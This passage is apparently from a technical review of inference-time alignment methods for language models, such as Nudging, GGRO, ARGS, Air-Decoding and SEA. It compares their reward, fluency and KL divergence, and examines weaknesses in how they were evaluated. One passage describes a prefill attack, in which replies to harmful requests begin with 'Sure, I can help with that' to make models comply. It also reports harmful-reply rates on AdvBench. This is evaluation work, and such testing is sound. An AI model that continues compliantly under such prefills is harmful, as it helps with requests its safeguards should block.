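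Two other methods combined the models at every step, on 200 questions from each test. Averaging the two models' predictions scored 48.0% with Llama-2, 65.9% with Gemma-2 and 36.9% with OLMo. Proxy tuning, which shifts the large model's predictions by the difference between a small trained model and a small untrained one, scored 53.2%, 61.2% and 36.3%. Nudging scored 58.0%, 70.9% and 42.0%. The comparison favours acting at a few steps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because Nudging also replaces words outright. The other two methods were also limited to the 5 or 100 most likely tokens from each model.

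The threshold didn't need precise tuning, because results stayed strong for γ between 0.2 and 0.5. When intermediate results were stored, nudging Llama-2-70b with a 7-billion-parameter model took only about 15% more computation than running the large model alone. On open-ended instructions, GPT-4o rated the answers about as highly as those of the large trained models. Again, none of the tests measured fluency by itself.

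### Nudging tokens from a reward model's gradient

Nudging needs a trained model to supply the words. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, replace it with an ordinary reward model. Their method, GGRO, works on one segment of text at a time:

1. The base model writes greedily until its entropy exceeds a threshold, which marks the end of a segment.
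2. The reward model's gradient suggests a new first token for the segment.
3. The base model rewrites the rest of the segment after that token.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has up to eight versions, then keeps the one with the highest reward.

The gradient estimates how the reward would change if a different token started the segment. One backward pass through the reward model gives this estimate for the whole vocabulary, whereas ARGS scores its candidates one by one. But the estimate can be far off, because it assumes the reward changes linearly and replacing a token is a large change. The paper's formula has a minus sign that, taken literally, would select the token expected to lower the reward most. This is probably a mistake, since the segments GGRO proposed had higher rewards on average than segments sampled from the base model.

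Lin and Zhang choose the nudging token without using the base model's probabilities. They limit the choice to the 25 tokens with the best gradients, but the program then takes the best of these, which it would have chosen without the limit. Like FUDGE's second cut, the limit doesn't remove words that don't fit. Fluency depends mainly on step 4, because an ungrammatical token is kept only if the reward model gives a higher score to the whole segment that follows from it. When Lin and Zhang drew the token at random in proportion to its gradient-based probability, incoherent tokens appeared often and results got worse.

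They compared GGRO with ARGS-greedy using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a base model in our sense although it already follows instructions, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. For the harmful requests, they began each reply with "Sure, I can help with that", which makes models much more likely to comply:

| Test | Unguided | ARGS-greedy | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to harmful requests | 54.0% | 43.1% | 26.2% |
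| Refusals of harmless requests | 6.0% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemini's score for helpfulness, out of 10 | 8.03 | 8.12 | 8.75 |
| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | 84.0% | 92.0% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | 44.1% | 51.4% | 54.0% |

GGRO did better than ARGS on every test. In direct comparisons on 150 helpfulness prompts, Gemini rated GGRO's response better in 52% of cases and ARGS's better in 36%, a difference of about two standard errors. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GGRO's advantage was smaller, and the helpfulness scores were almost equal (8.11 and 8.09).

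GGRO was also faster than ARGS on long answers, taking 367 minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions compared with 1,455. On short replies it was slower, taking 252 minutes compared with 212.

These results support the whole method rather than the gate alone. GGRO compares complete segments, while ARGS scores one token at a time, and comparing segments could help even if both methods guided every step. When Lin and Zhang removed the gradient and sampled segments from the base model, the share of harmful replies rose from 26% to 38%, still below the 43% for ARGS. The gradient therefore seems to account for most of the difference, and the comparison of segments for the rest.

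A better comparison for the gate is SEA, an earlier method that applies reward gradients to the entire response. Its text was often incoherent, although the base model tidied it up afterwards. Gemini rated its helpfulness at 7.34, below the 8.03 for unguided text. SEA differs from GGRO in other ways, but the result fits the idea that noisy guidance does less harm when it acts at only a few steps.

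Lin and Zhang also replaced their entropy gate with Nudging's top-probability gate. Harmful replies rose from 26% to 32%, and accuracy fell from 95% to 91% on ARC-Challenge and from 54.0% to 52.4% on MMLU-Pro. The entropy gate did better on all three tests, but the ARC-Challenge sample had only 100 questions and the MMLU-Pro sample 210, so the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

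### Confident steps that still need guidance

A gate based on the base model's uncertainty can't correct a confident mistake. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens may have large effects later in the text, and that many high-entropy steps don't involve an important choice. In the analysis behind Nudging, a threshold of 0.5 catches just over 80% of the positions where training changes the model's choice, but misses nearly 20% because the base model is confident there. Nudging's usual thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 are stricter and would miss more.

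Lin and Zhang varied GGRO's threshold on 100 harmful requests with the same compliant opening:

| Entropy threshold | Nudging tokens, share of text | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.2% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 13.8% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 9.7% | 26% |
| 1.75 | 8.5% | 30% |
| 2.0 | 6.3% | 38% |
| 2.5 | 3.1% | 38% |

Raising the entropy threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 made harmful replies noticeably more common, so steps in that range must include some important choices. Lowering it from 1.5 to 0.5 hardly helped. A quarter of the replies were still harmful, and the experiment can't show whether this was because entropy was low at the decisive steps or because the nudges failed there.

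Adding a second signal, such as the word list of Gu and colleagues, could catch some confident mistakes. The program could apply guidance when entropy is high or when toxic words have more than a set share of the probability. Both signals come from the base model's own prediction, so the program could still skip the scorer at all other steps. But a word list would miss a harmful instruction made up of ordinary words. To catch that, the program would have to run a scorer or a risk model at confident steps too, losing much of the saving in computation.

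## How coherent the text stays at the same level of reward

Any guided method can keep its text fluent by guiding weakly, so a low perplexity means little unless we also know the text's reward. A fair comparison requires running each method at several guidance weights and comparing the texts at equal reward. Most papers report only one weight per method.

The guidance strength chosen for a comparison can decide its result. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) tests a method that imitates a writing style by adding scores from an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it. With *Don Quixote* as the style, perplexity was 43.4 without guidance, 21.1 at a strength of 0.1 and over 1,500 at 0.8. A comparison that reported only one strength could therefore show perplexity at half the base model's level or about 35 times that level. The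 effect of a given strength also varied greatly by style. With scientific papers as the style, perplexity was already above 6,000 at a strength of 0.15.

### Reading two methods at equal reward

All the figures in this table are invented:

| Method | Weight | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| A | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| A | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 20 |
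| B | 10 | 6 | 26 |

If a paper reported only A at weight 1 and B at weight 10, A would look far more fluent (14 against 26), but B would have three times the reward. To compare them at a reward R that lies between two measured points, we can assume that perplexity follows a straight line from one point to the other:

P = P₁ + (P₂ − P₁) · (R − R₁)/(R₂ − R₁)

At a reward of 3, A has a perplexity of 14 + 4 · 1/2 = 16 and B has 20, so A is better. At a reward of 5, A has 40 and B has 20 + 6 · 2/3 = 24, so B is better. At a reward of 6, the two can't be compared because A never reaches that reward. The same kind of reversal occurs in RAD's sentiment results, where 20 candidates give lower perplexity than 50 until slightly more than half the continuations are positive.

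Straight-line interpolation is unreliable near a collapse in fluency. For *Don Quixote*, a line between the results at 0.1 and 0.8 would put perplexity at about 760 halfway, although the paper describes perplexity as stable up to a strength of about 0.6. The tested weights therefore need to be close together where fluency starts to fall.

A method can also reach the same reward at two different weights. In ARGS's sweep, reward rose and then fell as the weight increased, and *Commitment Before Realization* found that success rates declined at high weights on most of its tasks. The lower weight is usually the better choice, and testing only the higher one would make the method look worse than it is.

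### What to compare once the rewards are equal

Texts with equal reward can differ in perplexity for reasons other than fluency. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that perplexity tends to be higher for short texts, where each new word has less context to make it predictable, and for texts with a more complex vocabulary. If guidance makes responses shorter or their vocabulary more complex, perplexity can rise without any loss of fluency, so the texts being compared should be similar in length as well as reward.

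Some papers combine several measures into one. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) uses QText, the harmonic mean of diversity and a rescaled coherence, where coherence c is the average log-probability under a reference model:

rescaled coherence = (c − c_min + 1)/(c_max − c_min + 1)

The minimum and maximum come from the methods in the comparison, so a method's score depends on the other methods. If three methods have coherences of −1, −2 and −3, the method at −2 scores 2/3, or 0.67. Adding a fourth method at −9 raises that score to 8/9, or 0.89, although the text hasn't changed.

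Comparing methods at equal reward matters less when one method scores higher on every measure. *Collab* (2025), which combines several models during decoding, reports higher reward, diversity and coherence than its baselines. But its coherence score, like the one in ARGS, doesn't detect broken sentences.

No safeguard can achieve a lower KL divergence than plain guidance at the same reward. The plain guided distribution maximises the average score minus a penalty on divergence, so any other distribution with the same average score has at least as much divergence. The same holds for whole responses if r is the reward of the finished text and plain guidance acts on the response as a whole.

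The safeguards can still be useful, as the painting example shows. Over two positions, one after "The painting hung in the middle" and one after "The painting was", plain guidance at w = 1 gives an average total score of 2.63 and a divergence of 1.07 nats. A relative threshold of 0.1 leaves only "of" at the first position, so guidance can raise the score only at the second, and the weight has to rise to 1.05 to reach the same average. The divergence is then 1.13 nats, which is 6% higher, but the 2% chance of a misplaced "wonderful" is gone. Comparing divergence at equal reward would therefore favor plain guidance, even though it sometimes breaks the sentence.

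The same result helps explain an example in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. A base model gives a left-leaning answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1, and the user values them at 1 and 2. Guidance by those values at w = 1 gives an average user value of 1.23. If the reward model instead assigns 0 and 3, the average rises to 1.69. The original values at w = 3 produce the same distribution, so the gain in this example comes from stronger guidance. The divergence from the base model also rises, from 0.07 to 1.00 nats.

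With more than two possible answers, reshaping the reward can have effects that a larger weight can't. The paper proves that, if rewards must stay between 0 and a fixed maximum, the user does best when every answer above a threshold gets the maximum and every answer below it gets 0. According to the paper, this differs from simply raising the weight because the threshold depends on the prompt. But the proof concerns the best result for a fixed maximum reward, and at equal average value, plain guidance at a suitable weight would have the same divergence or less.

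### Air-Decoding, GeDi and DExperts with the same base model

Zhong and colleagues came close to an equal-reward comparison when they tested Air-Decoding. They ran the methods below on GPT-2 Medium, sampled from the top 200 tokens each time and measured perplexity with GPT-2 Large. For sentiment, each method continued 15 short openings, with 50 positive and 50 negative texts of 50 tokens for each opening. A classifier checked the sentiment, and three annotators rated a random 100 texts from 1 to 5:

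| Method | Weight | Wanted sentiment | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences | Fluency, human | Relevance, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | – | 69.1% | 34.89 | 0.77 | 3.56 | 2.54 |
| GeDi | 160 | 94.2% | 169.86 | 0.74 | 2.60 | 3.38 |
| DExperts | 2.4 | 94.7% | 51.99 | 0.85 | 3.02 | 3.51 |
| Air-Decoding | 140 | 96.8% | 26.66 | 0.78 | 3.96 | 4.03 |

The last three methods have similar accuracy but very different perplexities. Air-Decoding has both the highest accuracy and the lowest perplexity, so the comparison requires no interpolation. PPLM's text reads better than that of GeDi or DExperts, but it has the target sentiment much less often.

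Despite its weaknesses, perplexity closely matched the annotators' fluency ratings in the sentiment test. Ranking all eight systems by either measure gave the same order, except for one swapped neighbouring pair.

GeDi's sentiment accuracy, as measured by the classifier, was within three percentage points of Air-Decoding's, but annotators rated its relevance 0.65 points lower. A jumble of positive words can pass a classifier more easily than it can convince a reader, so two methods with the same accuracy may not convey the sentiment equally well.

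The shared limit of 200 tokens did not keep GeDi's text fluent, possibly because of the order of the steps. Air-Decoding's algorithm applies guidance to the whole vocabulary before sampling. As guidance grew stronger, fewer of the 200 most likely tokens after guidance were also among the base model's top 200. If the limit had been applied first, all of them would have been. Zhong and colleagues give the value of k for each baseline but don't say whether the limit came before or after guidance. GeDi's limit may also have come after, where it does almost nothing for fluency, so the result is weak evidence against a limit of 200 applied before guidance.

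Caution is also needed because this test ran GeDi at a weight of 160 with sampling, whereas Krause and colleagues used a weight of 30 with greedy decoding. Like Air-Decoding without its remedy, GeDi may keep losing fluency as its weight rises, even after its accuracy has stopped improving. If so, a much lower weight could have reached about 94% with far more fluent text. Where accuracy has levelled off, equal accuracy is not enough for a fair comparison, and each method should run at the lowest weight that reaches the plateau.

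The topic test gave a similar result. For each of 20 openings, each method generated 50 texts per topic on world news, sports, business and science. GeDi, at a weight of 150, reached 94.3% accuracy with a perplexity of 104.46 and a human fluency rating of 2.42. Air-Decoding, at a weight of 60, reached 97.2% with a perplexity of 31.18 and a rating of 3.87. DExperts was not in this test because it can't steer between more than two classes.

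Three of the four GeDi samples printed for this task end in a long row of exclamation marks. The exclamation mark is the first entry in GPT-2's vocabulary, so a numerical error in the program could have produced them. If so, GeDi's poor result on topics is partly due to that error rather than to how GeDi guides the text.

DExperts came much closer to Air-Decoding in detoxification than in sentiment control. On 203 prompts likely to provoke toxic text, DExperts had an average toxicity of 20.0% and a perplexity of 58.06, compared with 18.5% and 48.29 for Air-Decoding. Air-Decoding's perplexity was 17% lower, whereas for sentiment it was 49% lower. Human fluency ratings were 3.36 for DExperts and 3.56 for Air-Decoding. GeDi's toxicity of 20.5% and perplexity of 166.01 in this test come from another paper, so they are less directly comparable.

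Perplexities from different base models shouldn't be ranked together. When Zhong and colleagues moved Air-Decoding from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-2 Large, sentiment accuracy hardly changed (96.2%), but perplexity fell from 26.66 to 18.59. The larger model probably produces better text, but they also used GPT-2 Large to measure perplexity, and a model assigns lower perplexity to its own text.

### ARGS and Transfer Q* on newer models

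Hu and colleagues reran ARGS and Transfer Q* on two recent base models and compared them with their own value model. Guidance acted at every step, and the program sampled from the base model's top 10 tokens. ARGS and Transfer Q* used reward models of the same size as the base models, while a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the finished responses. Each figure is the average reward for 100 prompts:

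| Base model | Prompts | No guidance | ARGS | Transfer Q* | Value model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmful | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | General | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Harmful | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | General | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −8.52 |

ARGS raised the reward on harmful prompts by 3 to 4 points. On general instructions from AlpacaEval, it lowered Qwen's reward by more than 11 points and left Llama's almost unchanged. So even when the choice at each step is limited to ten tokens with high probability under the base model, a scorer that consistently ranks them badly can make the response much worse.

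The limit can't explain the 15-point gap between ARGS and the value model on Qwen's general instructions either, because both chose from the ten most likely tokens. The obvious difference is that only the value model was trained to score partial responses. Transfer Q*, which looks ahead, lost less than ARGS on the same instructions, which fits this explanation. But on Llama it did slightly worse than ARGS on both kinds of prompt.

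The strength of guidance may also have differed, even if every method used the default weight of 1, because some scorers' values may have varied more than others'. At a weight of 0, ARGS is the base model and would have scored about 1.81, so its score of −9.57 shows the effect of one setting. Testing a range of weights would show whether any of them lets ARGS beat the base model on these instructions.

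Without a measure of fluency for these runs, we also can't tell whether the responses lost reward because they were incoherent, repetitive or merely unhelpful.

One comparison does match quality, but it measures speed. Writing several responses and keeping the best took 5.5 to 18.9 times as long as doing the same with gated guidance, which needed fewer responses to reach the same quality. The guided version used about twice as much memory.

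### ARGS compared with choosing among whole responses

The clearest match between ARGS and an unguided model comes from *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SEA. The paper compares SEA with ARGS and with several ways of searching for a good response. Best-of-64 generates 64 complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chunk search extends several partial responses eight tokens at a time and keeps the most promising ones.

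The base models were versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including one trained by Meta to follow instructions ("1B Instruct" below). A single 3-billion-parameter reward model both guided and scored the text. Yuan and colleagues tried ARGS with weights of 1, 2, 4 and 6, in its greedy and sampling versions, and reported the best result. This makes an unlucky weight less likely, although there is still only one result per method. On 100 questions from TruthfulQA, the rewards and diversity scores were:

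| Decoding | 1B, reward | 1B, diversity | 3B, reward | 3B, diversity | 8B, reward | 8B, diversity | 1B Instruct, reward | 1B Instruct, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −6.14 | 0.86 | −4.17 | 0.89 | −4.23 | 0.86 | −4.87 | 0.85 |
| ARGS | −5.31 | 0.76 | −4.59 | 0.78 | −4.68 | 0.82 | −4.87 | 0.53 |
| Best-of-64 | −4.07 | 0.81 | −2.73 | 0.85 | −3.10 | 0.85 | −3.01 | 0.83 |
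| Chunk search | −3.95 | 0.86 | −2.59 | 0.87 | −3.18 | 0.83 | −3.17 | 0.85 |
| SEA | −3.64 | 0.90 | −2.93 | 0.91 | −2.66 | 0.87 | −1.80 | 0.87 |

For 1B Instruct, ARGS and the unguided model had the same reward, and each gave truthful answers 72% of the time. But ARGS repeated itself more, with a diversity of 0.53 compared with 0.85 for the unguided model. Diversity is a product of three fractions, so about 19% of short word sequences were repeats with ARGS and 5% without it. ARGS improved only the share of informative answers, from 95% to 99%, and with 100 questions that difference could easily be chance.

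Rejection sampling and ARGS also had similar rewards on the 1B model. Rejection sampling, which accepts a candidate only if its reward is high enough, had a reward of −5.26 and a diversity of 0.83, while ARGS had a reward of −5.31 and a diversity of 0.76.

Best-of-64 had higher reward and higher diversity than ARGS on all four models. A likely reason is that it samples all 64 candidates from the base model without changing how tokens are chosen. The reward model then scores only finished responses, as it was trained to do.

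ARGS earned less reward than the unguided 3B and 8B models even after tuning, which is odd. Yuan and colleagues may have chosen its settings by a measure other than reward. On the 8B model, for example, ARGS raised the share of truthful answers from 62% to 73% while its reward fell.

SEA's high diversity score isn't fairly comparable with the others, because the base model rewrites the response after SEA has optimised it, with instructions to fix repetitive language and complete unfinished sentences. Yuan and colleagues describe no such step for the other methods. The diversity score also doesn't detect grammatical errors. In one of the paper's sample answers, SEA produces the phrase "the fundamental particle predicted but the Standard Model" to describe the Higgs boson.

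### Where the results agree and conflict

In both sets of reruns, ARGS was more useful on harmful requests than elsewhere. On the 520 requests in AdvBench, Yuan and colleagues found that it cut harmful responses from 66% to 26% for the 1B model, from 51% to 23% for the 3B model and from 14% to 8% for the 8B model. ARGS may help more on harmful requests because the opening tokens are important in refusals.

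A higher reward did not always come with fewer harmful responses. On the 1B model, choosing the best of 32 responses gave a higher reward than ARGS (−8.07 against −8.76), but 44% of the responses were harmful, compared with 26% for ARGS. On the 8B model, ARGS and best-of-64 had similar rates of harmful responses (8.3% and 8.9%), but ARGS took 63 seconds per response and best-of-64 took 7.

The studies disagree about whether ARGS harms reasoning. With 1B Instruct, it lowered accuracy from 32% to 20% on GSM8K and from 27.5% to 7% on the harder MATH problems. Lin and Zhang found that it raised accuracy on both ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro with an 8-billion-parameter model. They also used a larger reward model and multiple-choice tests. In a worked calculation, a single wrong digit can spoil the answer, so guidance at every token has more opportunities to do harm.

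The MATH results also show that reward can be a misleading basis for comparison. Best-of-64 raised the average reward from 6.19 to 7.41, but accuracy fell from 27.5% to 16%. Two methods with the same reward could therefore differ greatly in accuracy.

The evidence on SEA also conflicts. Three language model judges gave it win rates of 90% to 93%, compared with 71% to 76% for choosing the best of 128 responses. But Lin and Zhang found that its text was often incoherent, and Gemini rated it less helpful than unguided text.

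Yuan and colleagues present their win rates alongside nearly equal KL divergences, 3.91 for SEA and 3.86 for best-of-128. These two figures probably measure different things, so the comparison may not be matched. The best-of-N values exactly match log N − (N − 1)/N, a standard formula for the divergence of a whole response. For one SEA response of about 50 tokens, the paper reports a divergence of roughly 5 to 8 nats at each position, which would add up to at least 250 nats. The 3.91 is therefore more likely to be an average per token, and SEA may have moved much further from the base model than best-of-128 did.
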